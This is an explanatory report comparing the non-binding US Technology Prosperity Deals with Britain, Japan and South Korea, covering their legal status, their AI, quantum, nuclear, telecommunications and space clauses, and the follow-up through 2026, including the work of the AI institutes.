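# The US Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea, October 2025, and the British text they followed

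## What is a Technology Prosperity Deal, and how far does it bind the countries that sign it?

A Technology Prosperity Deal is a non-binding memorandum in which the United States and one partner country set out how they intend to work together on artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology and several other fields. President Donald Trump and British Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the first deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Japan and South Korea signed theirs in late October, during Trump's trip to Asia, and Sweden signed in 2026.

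Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed both Asian deals for the United States. OSTP advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister of state for science and technology policy, signed in Tokyo on 28 October. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, signed the next day in Gyeongju, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting, according to IANS's *S. Korea, US sign cooperation deal on AI, space, mobile networks*. In *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House described the two deals as "building on the success" of the British one and said they aimed to align regulation and standards, speed up research and strengthen national security.

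The United States deliberately signed these deals with one partner at a time. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Kratsios said "We reject global governance of AI innovation" in a speech in Japan on the day of the Tokyo signing, and that he wanted bilateral agreements to be the foundation instead.

The American Presidency Project's *Memorandum of Understanding* page lists the two technology deals alongside trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia and minerals accords with Japan and Thailand, all from the same trip. The large sums were in separate investment pledges, which BowerGroupAsia's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* puts at $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) divides the Korean pledge into $150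 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other investment, alongside a US tariff of 15 percent on most Korean goods.

### A shared template

All three deals have a preamble, a statement of purpose, a long list of areas of cooperation, and a few closing clauses on legal status, how the deal starts and how a party can leave. The British text (the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*) and the Japanese text (the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, 2025) open with the same sentence, on using science and technology "to usher in the next Golden Age of Innovation". The Korean text has the same theme, as Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* notes. The drafters adapted the rest of the preamble to the partner. In the British preamble, Britain and the United States are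 each other's "most trusted security and defense partners", while the Japanese preamble mentions stability in the Indo-Pacific and an older science agreement between the two countries.

The British and Japanese texts each have a one-sentence purpose clause. The British clause names AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies, while the Japanese clause refers only to "strategic science and technology disciplines", which are identified in the text's list of areas.

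That list takes up most of each document, and AI comes first in it. Two items appear in all three deals. The first is joint promotion of "full stack" AI exports, which means selling together everything a customer needs to run AI, including chips, data centers, models, software and applications. The second is a partnership between the government bodies that test and study advanced AI models, usually called AI safety institutes. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, while Japan and South Korea still use "AI Safety Institute". The Korean institute opened in November 2024 to respond to AI's risks, as The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reported.

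The Technology Prosperity Deals are worded to create no legal obligations. A treaty typically has "Parties" that "shall" do things once it "enters into force", whereas these deals have "Participants" who "intend to collaborate", and the documents become "operative". The drafters kept to this standard diplomatic vocabulary for non-binding texts even where the content looks firm. The British deal, for example, gives the end of 2028 as the date for full independence from Russian nuclear fuel, but only in a list of what the focus areas for collaboration "are expected to include", so a government that missed the date would not breach a legal obligation.

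### The closing clauses compared

The closing clauses of the British and Japanese texts rule out legal obligations and state that nothing in the texts commits the participants to spend money. For the Korean deal, Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025), an AI-assisted news summary, describes the terms on legal force, start and exit, and McKenzie confirms that the deal is not binding and carries no funding.

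| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade framework | When both sides have signed | On the date of the last signature |
| Legal force | None | None, under domestic or international law | None |
| Money committed | None | None | None |
| Changes | By written decision of both | By written decision of both | By mutual decision |
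| Exit | Written notice; takes effect on an agreed date, or else after 180 days | Written notice; takes effect on an agreed date, or else after 180 days | Mutual decision or written notice |
| Follow-up | Ministerial working group within six months of the start; formal talks on progress within twelve months and yearly after that | No working group and no reviews | Working group, which the two governments agreed in February 2026 to launch |

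The 180-day notice period has little of the effect it would have in a contract, where obligations continue until the notice expires. Here there are no obligations to continue, and a government that loses interest can simply stop scheduling meetings.

The British text includes "joint funding opportunities" among its plans for AI research, and the Japanese text gives a role to the US National Science Foundation, the Japan Science and Technology Agency and RIKEN, Japan's large public research institute. Any grants would have to come from budgets those bodies already hold or that legislatures approve later.

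The British deal is between the two governments and names no office to represent them, whereas in the Japanese deal OSTP represents the US government and the Cabinet Office represents Japan's "for the purposes of Science and Technology Policy". Both are coordinating offices at the center of government. The ministries and agencies that would do most of the work appear further down, as bodies through which the participants intend to cooperate. The memorandum sets out what leaders want from those agencies, but much of what the agencies do will depend on how long the leaders keep pressing for it.

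The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the official compilation of presidential documents, filed both Asian deals as joint statements, the heading for declarations that leaders make together. It filed the Japanese text as a *Joint Statement by President Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan* (2025) and the Korean one as a *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*. The White House uses the term loosely when it calls the deals "bilateral agreements". Cole Donovan, who worked on international science policy at OSTP and the State Department and is now at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told McKenzie that they are not international agreements in the formal, legal sense, because they do not bind the countries that signed them.

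### What the British condition did

Of the three deals, only the British one requires more than signature to take effect. It builds on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade framework that London and Washington reached in May 2025, and becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" in formalizing and carrying out that framework. The clause does not define substantive progress and assigns no one to judge whether it has occurred, so either government can maintain that the technology deal has not yet begun.

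The deadlines in the follow-up clauses also run from the date the deal becomes operative. If that had been the day of signature, the ministerial working group would have been due by 18 March 2026 and the first formal talks on progress by 18 September 2026. A delay in the trade talks can postpone both indefinitely, and neither side has to give notice.

The United States reportedly suspended the deal in December 2025, within three months of signing it. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, cites a New York Times article of 13 December and writes that the deal fell through "almost immediately" over continuing trade disputes, including those over Britain's restrictions on American farm products, its online safety regulation and its digital services tax. The technology memorandum mentions none of these subjects, but they became relevant to it through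 its one sentence about the Economic Prosperity Deal.

The tax dispute is the oldest. Britain's Digital Services Tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and it applies only to firms with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain. The first Trump administration threatened tariffs over it in 2020, arguing that it singled out American companies such as Google and Amazon. Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government came close to cutting the tax in exchange for lower tariffs but left it in place.

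Talks on the technology deal had restarted by February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but efforts to settle the disputes over the digital tax and online safety rules remained stalled. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that in August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100 percent tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff", and that Britain signaled it would reconsider the tax. The government of Andy Burnham, who had by then succeeded Starmer, was willing to "discuss" it. According to Kirkwood, Politico reported that Britain was thinking of replacing the tax with a global arrangement once one existed, which falls well short of scrapping it. Campaign groups urged Burnham not to trade the tax away. In late October 2026 Kirkwood still described the technology deal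 as only partly revived and its future as uncertain.

The memorandum seems to have had some value, even though one side could halt it without breaking any commitment. Suspending it makes sense as a bargaining move only if Washington thought London wanted the deal. British ministers apparently did, and still valued the format months later. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, the business secretary, proposed that Britain and the European Union explore a similar technology partnership, as Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. It is hard to tell how much the suspension itself moved Britain, because a 100 percent tariff is a far heavier threat than a delay to joint research programs, and the British shift on the tax came after the tariff threat.

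The condition also did nothing to secure the private investment announced at the signing. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, were among the firms that pledged a combined £31 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. The pledges were not part of the memorandum, and Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of them.

The texts that Japan and South Korea signed took effect at once and have no comparable clause that would let a trade dispute stop them. The Korean case offers a limited test of this. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reported in November that South Korea's wider trade and investment deal with Trump had run into trouble, with investment delays holding back nuclear cooperation. Officials kept discussing the technology deal, however. In August a Korean vice minister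 of science and the US chief technology officer discussed progress on its working group, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree to expand cooperation in nuclear, high-energy physics* (2026). Washington could still stop acting on either deal at any time, but it would have no written condition to cite.

### The older science agreements

The United States already had formal science and technology agreements with Japan and South Korea when it signed the new memoranda. These are ordinary international agreements with standing arrangements for carrying them out. The Korean agreement has a joint committee of the agencies that run research in both countries. OSTP, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the US standards institute, NIST, attended its May 2023 meeting, as did several Korean ministries and research institutes, according to the White House's *Readout of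 U.S.-ROK Joint Committee Meeting* (2023). The agenda included data sharing, the movement of researchers between the two countries, measurement standards, and research security, which means protecting research institutions from technology theft and undisclosed foreign influence. Research security and measurement also appear in the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal with South Korea, so part of that deal restates work already under way under an agreement with a firmer legal footing.

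In 2023 the two governments extended the Korean agreement for ten years. In July 2024 Tokyo and Washington extended Japan's for only 18 months, to around January 2026, less than three months after the Tokyo signing. Donovan thought the new memorandum signaled an intention to extend the old agreement again, and its preamble does call that agreement "existing". It is unclear whether the two governments later renewed it. McKenzie asked the State Department about its status in October 2025, during a government shutdown, and got no answer. Earlier that year the department had closed its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which negotiated and oversaw thousands of agreements on scientific collaboration.

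If the Japanese agreement did lapse, the memorandum could not replace it. As Donovan pointed out, the drafters wrote the new deals to avoid conflict with the older agreements, and the Japanese text includes a statement that nothing in it should affect them. The memorandum also has no rules on matters such as who owns the results of joint research, which formal science agreements commonly include.

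Donovan thought the Technology Prosperity Deals most closely resembled the non-binding cooperation documents of earlier administrations, such as the statements on quantum cooperation that the United States developed with other countries under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. On this view, the deals are a familiar instrument with a new name and new "Golden Age" language. Donovan thought they could still lead to significant collaboration if both governments gave them enough support. But new joint projects might have to go through "the full proposal and review process on each side", and Donovan warned that tangible results could be years away.

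## How do the Japanese and Korean texts differ from the British one on AI?

The AI chapters of the British and Japanese texts each have a short opening paragraph and a list of eight focus areas. The first three British items are about research. The Japanese list starts with one item on research and one on computing hardware, followed by items on policy, exports, enforcement and guidelines. The Korean chapter is much closer to the Japanese one than to the British. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy, called the two Asian memoranda "nearly identical in structure and scope".

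The British chapter is titled "Accelerating AI Innovation". The Japanese one is titled "Accelerating AI Adoption and Innovation", and the Korean title is similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025). Adoption here means getting companies, hospitals, schools and public bodies to use AI.

Hoodline quotes the Korean text's opening sentence on AI. Digital Watch and *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarize other Korean clauses.

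| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Joint flagship programs, shared computing time, automated laboratories, AI for space | "Use-inspired" research through named funders | Large-scale projects and researcher exchanges, in a passage on basic science |
| Data | New scientific datasets | No clause | "AI-ready datasets" |
| Policy | Frameworks to support US- and UK-led AI adoption | Frameworks to support a Japan- and US-led AI "ecosystem" | "Pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" |
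| Exports | Chips, data centers and models | Infrastructure, hardware, models, software, applications and standards | "Trusted AI technology stacks", with possible deals "across Asia and beyond" |
| Protection measures | No clause | Enforcement of existing measures, stronger measures, resilient AI supply chains | Stronger enforcement |
| Guidelines and standards | Standards for AI models | Harmonized guidelines, industry standards | Industry standards |
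| AI institutes | "Advancing" the partnership | "Advancing and refocusing" the partnership | Joint work on measurement and standards |
| Skills and children | Workforce skills | Children's "digital wellbeing", education, future jobs | Children's "digital wellbeing", AI education |

### Research, computing and data

The British list, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, begins with joint "Flagship Research programs". The American participants would be the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and ARPA-H, a health research agency. Their British partners would be the science ministry and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder. The subjects include biotechnology, fusion energy, and precision medicine for cancer and for rare and chronic diseases.

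Scientists in these programs would get computing time through two public schemes, the US National AI Research Resource and the British AI Research Resource. Both would use their existing review procedures. The second item covers automated laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human involvement. The third is a partnership between NASA and the UK Space Agency to develop AI models for space missions, including "lunar and Martian foundational models", presumably large general-purpose models for work on the Moon and Mars.

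The Japanese text, published by the Cabinet Office of Japan, has a single research item. RIKEN, the National Science Foundation and two Japanese funding agencies would support "use-inspired initiatives", meaning research with a practical application in mind. The item doesn't specify a field of science or any shared computing time, and it leaves out the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run the most powerful American research supercomputers. It therefore tells a Japanese scientist little beyond who the funders are, whereas a British scientist who wants to join a project on AI for fusion can work out from the British memorandum which agencies to approach.

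The Japanese text is firmer than the British one on hardware. The US and Japan intend to deepen cooperation on high-performance computing, leading-edge semiconductors and quantum computing, whereas the US and UK are "exploring opportunities" to build secure AI infrastructure and support new hardware. This is probably because Japan makes much of the world's chipmaking equipment and materials.

The Korean text refers to "AI-ready datasets", meaning data already cleaned, labeled and documented so that developers can train models on it directly. The closest phrase in the British text covers only scientific data. The drafters of each text also expected AI to change slightly different sectors. The Korean text lists "healthcare, advanced manufacturing, and education", as New Kerala's *US-South Korea Tech Deal* reports, while the Japanese text has biotechnology in place of manufacturing.

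### Policy, exports and guidelines

All three deals include "pro-innovation" AI policy, the Trump administration's usual term for light regulation. The British clause would support "U.S. and UK-led AI technology adoption", while the Japanese one would support the adoption of a jointly led "ecosystem". That aim is broader because an ecosystem includes the suppliers, software and standards that grow up around a product and make it costly to replace. The Japanese list of exports is longer for the same reason, adding software, applications and "related standards" to the chips, data centers and models in the British clause. A foreign government that buys equipment along with its standards is likely to buy compatible equipment next time.

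The Korean text describes the stacks as "trusted", a word American officials generally use for technology without Chinese suppliers. Asia Business Daily interpreted the Korean AI clauses as an effort to strengthen cooperation "with China in mind". It also reported that shortly before the signings, Chinese Premier Li Qiang had urged South Korea and Japan to do more scientific and technological work with China.

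Only the Japanese list has a separate item on guidelines. American and Japanese officials would study each other's guidelines for developing and adopting AI, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". Japan steers companies' use of AI largely through voluntary guidelines, so officials could bring the two countries' practices closer without a vote in parliament. Some of this work already existed. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists among its publications a "crosswalk", a table that matches the terms of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with those of NIST's risk management framework (Japan AISI, 2026).

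### Protection measures

Unlike the British AI chapter, the Japanese and Korean ones include provisions on keeping technology from rivals. These "protection measures" are mainly export controls.

The Japanese text covers these measures twice, more strongly the second time. In the opening paragraph, the governments intend to enforce existing measures rigorously "while acknowledging the importance of strengthening such measures". In the list of focus areas, they intend to "strengthen" them. A Japanese official reluctant to add new controls could quote the opening paragraph, and an American official who wants them could quote the list. The item in the list also covers supply chains for the AI stack, and these two aims can conflict because tighter controls can interrupt supply.

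In the Korean sentence, the governments would work on "strengthening the enforcement of technology protection measures". That would make enforcement stricter but leaves open whether the rules would change. Digital Watch describes the plan as enforcement of "compute protection", where compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI. Compute is harder to protect than chips because, as Kim (2026) points out in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, governments designed export controls for physical goods. A customer abroad can use a data center's processors without receiving any equipment. Controls on compute would therefore have to cover who may rent it as well as who may buy the hardware.

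Japan and South Korea matter more than Britain to the American controls on China because Japanese firms make chipmaking machines and Korean firms make most of the advanced memory that AI processors need. If those firms sell freely to China, the American restrictions achieve less. Before the Korean deal was signed, an unnamed official describing it spoke openly of tighter export controls on AI, according to Firstpost's *Trump in Seoul* (2025), which drew on a Bloomberg report.

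The United States was itself less strict in practice that week. On 30 October, the day after the Gyeongju signing, Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping. BowerGroupAsia reports that under the resulting deal the United States would delay extending its restrictions on advanced chips to more companies, and China would delay its limits on rare earth exports. Japanese and Korean officials could reasonably wonder how long any measure they helped to enforce would stay in place.

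### The clause on the AI institutes

Before the deals, the American institute had worked most closely with the British one. In late 2024 the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American institute's work with the Japanese and Korean institutes was mainly shared guidance, workshops and an international network of such bodies. The American institute founded that network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, and the United States chaired it in the first year.

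The British clause is about "advancing" the partnership between CAISI and the AI Security Institute, while the Japanese clause is about "advancing and refocusing" the one between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute. "Refocusing" implies that the earlier work had the wrong focus, though the clause does not identify what was wrong with it. The institutes' mission also changes, from promoting "secure AI innovation" in the British text to promoting "AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" in the Japanese one. Security is therefore a quality of the innovation in the British text and a means to more innovation in the Japanese text.

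The British and Japanese clauses both include best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, which here means methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how reliably. The British institutes would also develop standards "for AI models". The Japanese clause refers to "industry standards development", which suggests the voluntary technical standards that companies negotiate in standards bodies.

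The British and Japanese clauses differ more in what they cover. The British clause concerns "the most advanced model capabilities". Testers might check whether a new model can help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they often need early access from the developer. The Japanese clause covers "both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications". Work on applications could include checking the accuracy of a diagnostic tool in a hospital. The Japanese clause also states a purpose, "to drive continued AI adoption", that the British clause lacks. The British clause ends with "exchanging talent between the Institutes", but the Japanese text has no staff exchange. That omission may matter more than any change of wording, since much of the skill in testing models is practical and people pass it on by working together.

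The contrast is limited, because adoption also appears in the British chapter's opening paragraph, where metrology and evaluations are meant to "enable adoption and advance our collective security". The White House's October 2025 release on the Asian deals describes both partnerships as refocused on "metrology and standards innovation". It leaves out the study of advanced models, which the Japanese text includes.

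Some of the evidence points to a retreat from safety testing. CAISI had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. According to Japan AISI, Britain became coordinator of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2025, and the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in February 2026. If the names reflect priorities, the deals steered two allied institutes away from studying dangers and towards helping AI to spread.

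But the names may have changed more than the work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 to evaluate their models before release. Developers may give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse, which suggests that CAISI is still interested in dangerous capabilities. The emphasis on innovation was not new to Tokyo either. In its 2025 report, Japan AISI described its task as to "both address risks and drive innovation".

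The Korean institute's work with the Americans in 2026 fits this second interpretation. From 26 to 29 January, the US State Department held a technical exchange at the institute's offices in Pangyo, near Seoul, on the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 30 Korean researchers attended, with 11 Americans from the State Department, CAISI and the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

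Three months after the "refocusing", the participants discussed work that would ordinarily be called safety testing, and paid particular attention to biology. American specialists led sessions on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on benchmarks for chemical and biological research. The Korean researchers presented tests of AI agents in sealed environments, automatic generation of test questions about chemical and biological weapons, and methods for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also presented work on how much a model adds to what a malicious user could do alone.

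The exchange is weaker evidence of what the deal achieved. The State Department convened it, CAISI was one of several American participants, and Korea AISI presents it as a follow-up to a workshop at Livermore in August 2025, before the deal was signed. The deal's own US–Korean working group first met later, on 9 April. DigitalToday (2026) reported that AI is among the group's subjects. Its subcommittees were to choose specific projects, with results due at a joint science committee meeting at the end of the year.

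The public evidence of joint work with the Japanese institute in 2026 comes from the ten-member network. Its members met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning and completed their first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for independent evaluators and roughly shows what metrology for AI involves in practice. An evaluator first decides what a test is meant to establish and picks a suitable benchmark, then fixes the model's settings and the scoring rules so that others can compare results, makes a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability, and keeps logs that can reveal errors.

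This work serves safety and commerce equally well, since a regulator and a hospital buying software both need scores they can trust. CAISI also did it through a multilateral network that includes Britain, the European Union and Kenya, although Kratsios presented the bilateral deals as the alternative to global governance. The network issues voluntary guidance, which the administration evidently finds easier to accept than international rules.

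### Children and the First Lady's initiative

The British AI chapter does not mention children, though it has an item on developing the workforce and sharing the benefits of AI among citizens. In the Japanese text, the governments intend to work on "safeguarding our children's digital wellbeing", and a separate item promotes education and technology "for children to flourish in the digital era". The Korean text uses "fostering" instead of "safeguarding", which sounds less protective. BowerGroupAsia told its clients that the deals promote "online child safety mechanisms", but the Japanese text contains no such mechanism. It sets no age limit, places no duty on platforms and creates no body to supervise them.

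South Korea also joined Fostering the Future Together, a global initiative that First Lady Melania Trump established to promote technology and education for children. In the White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future* (2025), her office called the Korean deal the first agreement of its kind within her coalition. The commitment is slight even for a non-binding text, since the two governments agreed only to discuss promoting AI education, including through participation in the initiative.

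### Data hosting and platform rules in South Korea

In its October release, the White House said that under the Korean deal the United States would work with South Korea to reduce "operational burdens" for technology companies and digital platforms, a claim it did not make about the Japanese deal. They would do so with particular attention to "removing barriers to innovative data hosting architectures", meaning barriers created by rules on where and how companies store data. The official in Firstpost's report likewise expected the deal to simplify storing and using data across borders.

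Neither subject appears in the sentence on AI that Hoodline quotes from the memorandum, or in the Korean science ministry's account of the AI clauses, as reported by Asia Business Daily. The closest phrase in the quoted sentence is "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which an American negotiator could stretch to cover storage rules. The release describes a goal the United States will work towards and contains no Korean promise to change a particular law.

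The most likely target is South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program, whose certification companies need to sell cloud services to public bodies. The program requires local data processing and Korean encryption standards, and for moderately sensitive work it favors physically separate machines over software separation, as ITIF's *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) explains. Large American providers spread data across shared machines in many countries, so they would have to build a nearly separate Korean system to comply. ITIF, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, argues that the rules effectively exclude these providers, even after recent reforms opened a path to alternative certifications.

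After the signing, Seoul moved partly in the opposite direction. Its AI Action Plan for 2026–2028 would loosen privacy rules that lower the quality of training data by making developers disguise the identities in personal data. But the same plan introduces a requirement to keep data in the country, according to ITIF's *Why Korea Should Rethink Data Localization to Become an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The White House had said it would work to remove this kind of barrier to data hosting.

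The firmer Korean commitments are in a separate document, the White House fact sheet that accompanied the trade and investment deal in November 2025. In it, the two governments committed to ensuring that American companies face no discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services, including in platform regulation and the network usage fees that telecom operators charge for carrying heavy traffic. They also committed to easing cross-border data transfers.

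The platform dispute continued regardless. The Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws* (2025) reported in late November that American objections had slowed Korean plans for new platform laws. But on 9 December Lee Jeong-mun, a lawmaker from the ruling party, introduced a bill on fairness between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American platforms, objects in *Korea's Proposal on the Fairness of Online Platform Intermediary Transactions* (2026) that the bill would impose duties on platforms that physical retailers do not have, and would greatly expand the powers of the Korean antitrust authority. The think tank ITIF adds in *Korea's Online Platform Fairness Bill Risks Becoming Digital Non-Tariff Barrier* (2025) that even a neutrally worded law would fall mostly on American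 firms, because they run many of the largest platforms.

The head of the antitrust authority, Ju Biung-ghi, rejects the charge of discrimination. According to PYMNTS, he argues that network effects let a few platforms dominate the world market, and that rules against excessive monopoly power promote competition. South Korea also has large platforms, such as Naver and Kakao, so a law aimed at large platforms would not burden only American companies. An American negotiator contesting the bill can cite the fact sheet's specific wording on platform regulation, which is a much stronger basis for complaint than a general phrase about "pro-innovation" policy.

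## What do the deals say about quantum and other technologies, and what has been done?

Quantum technology uses the behavior of matter and light at the smallest scales. Quantum computers could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, such as simulating complex molecules. Quantum sensors make very precise measurements, and quantum networks link these computers and sensors.

The British deal has a chapter on quantum technology, "Securing Quantum Advantage", in which the two governments call themselves "the world's leading quantum nations" and aim to be the first to reach quantum advantage. That is the point at which a quantum computer does something useful that ordinary computers can't do in a practical amount of time. The chapter, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, has seven items, some of them specific enough for an official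 to start organizing.

A benchmarking taskforce would work on ways to compare quantum hardware, software and algorithms. Manufacturers publish different measures of performance, so a buyer can't easily tell which machine is better. In a Quantum Code Challenge, researchers would look for algorithms suited to real problems. An industry exchange program would connect quantum companies with possible customers in defense, health, finance and energy. The remaining items cover using AI and high-performance computing to develop quantum algorithms, early work towards technical standards, and, in two nearly identical items, quantum sensors.

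The Japanese text, from the Cabinet Office of Japan, has one paragraph on quantum technology, which covers much of the same work but sets up no programs. "Leading quantum institutions and national laboratories" would assess performance, develop algorithms, and address the problems that quantum devices have outside the laboratory. The paragraph also includes training for young scientists and engineers. Quantum computing also appears in the AI chapter, beside advanced semiconductors, and quantum networks appear under telecommunications.

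The quantum paragraph in the Japanese deal ends with a plan to align efforts "in securing technology and supply chains", which the British quantum chapter lacks. The White House described this part of both Asian deals as protecting quantum technologies. The AI chapters differ in the same way.

The quantum paragraph in the Korean deal covers interoperable standards, secure supply chains and closer partnerships between institutions, according to Digital Watch. Much of this was already on the two governments' agenda. They had signed a joint statement on quantum cooperation on 25 April 2023 (National Quantum Initiative, *The United States and Republic of Korea Sign Joint Statement*, 2023).

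In July 2024 the United States also launched the Quantum Development Group, whose 13 members include Britain, Japan and South Korea. The group works on supply chains, research security, investment and standards, so the quantum clauses in the Japanese and South Korean deals largely repeat its agenda bilaterally. The Trump administration has kept using the group and sent a delegation to its sixth meeting, in South Korea in October 2026. The State Department commented that "Who sets the rules matters", according to The Korea Times' *US highlights quantum technology cooperation with S. Korea, other partners* (2026).

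### Fields chosen to suit each partner

Outside AI and quantum technology, the three deals overlap less.

| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Reactors, fuel, licensing, exports | No clause | No clause |
| Fusion | Research facilities, shared regulation | Components, materials, the JT-60SA machine | No clause |
| Drugs and biotechnology | Only as a subject for AI research | Supply chains | Supply chains |
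| Telecommunications | 6G | 6G, Open RAN, submarine cables | 6G |
| Space | Only as a subject for AI research | Moon missions, space station, orbital debris | Small satellite, lunar deliveries |
| Navigation and timing | More resilient timing | No clause | GPS-compatible Korean system |
| Basic research | No separate clause | No separate clause | Large projects, researcher exchanges |
| Research security | Yes | Yes | Yes |

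The British deal's nuclear chapter has eight items, two of them on fusion. American and British regulators would aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. The governments would also promote reactor exports and explore nuclear-powered shipping, possibly with a shipping corridor between the two countries.

Washington has pursued nuclear power with Japan and South Korea through the larger trade and investment deals. For example, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from Prime Minister Takaichi's visit in March lists a Japanese investment of up to $40 billion in small reactors, which GE Vernova Hitachi would build in Tennessee and Alabama.

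The Japanese text does include fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The clause is mostly about engineering and covers magnets, fuel, materials and the "blanket", the layer around a reactor's core that captures heat and produces new fuel. It also includes research at JT-60SA, a Japanese machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in a ring. The British fusion items are more political, with plans for harmonized regulation and a "U.S. and UK-led global fusion energy market".

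BowerGroupAsia notes that the Japanese deal includes fusion but the Korean one does not. A lack of Korean expertise can't explain the difference, since the White House says the Korea Institute of Fusion Energy took part in the joint science committee's 2023 meeting.

The Asian deals add a passage on medicines and biotechnology. In the Japanese version, the governments would find and fix weak points in supply chains, including at the contract firms that drug companies hire to run research or manufacture their products. American politicians have worried for years about relying on Chinese contract firms and ingredients, though the passage does not mention China. Japan and South Korea both have companies that could replace the Chinese suppliers.

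All three deals include joint work on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and its international standards. The Japanese clause is the most detailed. It includes Open RAN, a way of building the radio part of a mobile network with common connections between components, so that an operator can combine equipment from several suppliers. Conventional networks tend to tie operators to one supplier. The US and Japanese governments have both promoted Open RAN as an alternative to relying on Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. The clause also covers submarine cables, because Japan is a hub for cables between North America and Asia.

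On space, the Japanese text continues a broad partnership that includes the International Space Station and NASA's Artemis program of missions to the Moon. The Korean clauses are narrower. McKenzie lists a small satellite on the Artemis II mission, deliveries to the Moon by private landers, possible work on future stations in low Earth orbit, and the Korea Positioning System, a satellite navigation network that South Korea plans to make compatible with GPS.

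The Korean passage on basic research mattered particularly in Seoul because the US Department of Energy had put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries earlier in 2025. Researchers from those countries face extra checks before they can work with the department's laboratories. Asia Business Daily reported that the promise of exchanges appeared to have eased much of the resulting concern. However, the promise came from OSTP, not the Energy Department, which maintains the list.

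The research security clauses are similar, but small differences suggest how Washington ranked its partners. In the British text, each government acknowledges the other's "mature approaches", and the two would lead allies to adopt "similarly rigorous practices". The Japanese text has no such compliment, and the governments would "share" practices with allies. The British and Korean deals include joint analysis of threats, but the Japanese one does not. This may reflect long-standing American worries about how well Japan protects secrets, though the text contains no explanation.

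### Projects already under way in October 2025

Donovan, the former OSTP official, warned when the Asian deals were signed that tangible results could be years away. About a year of follow-up now allows a first test of that warning, but some of the projects in the memoranda were well advanced before the signing.

The Korean satellite K-RadCube measures radiation in space and tests how well Korean-made chips withstand it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Trump's visit to South Korea mentions the satellite alongside the technology deal. But The Asia Business Daily's *CubeSat Developed with Korean Technology* reports that the Korean space agency and NASA agreed in May 2025 to put it on Artemis II, five months before the deal was signed in Gyeongju.

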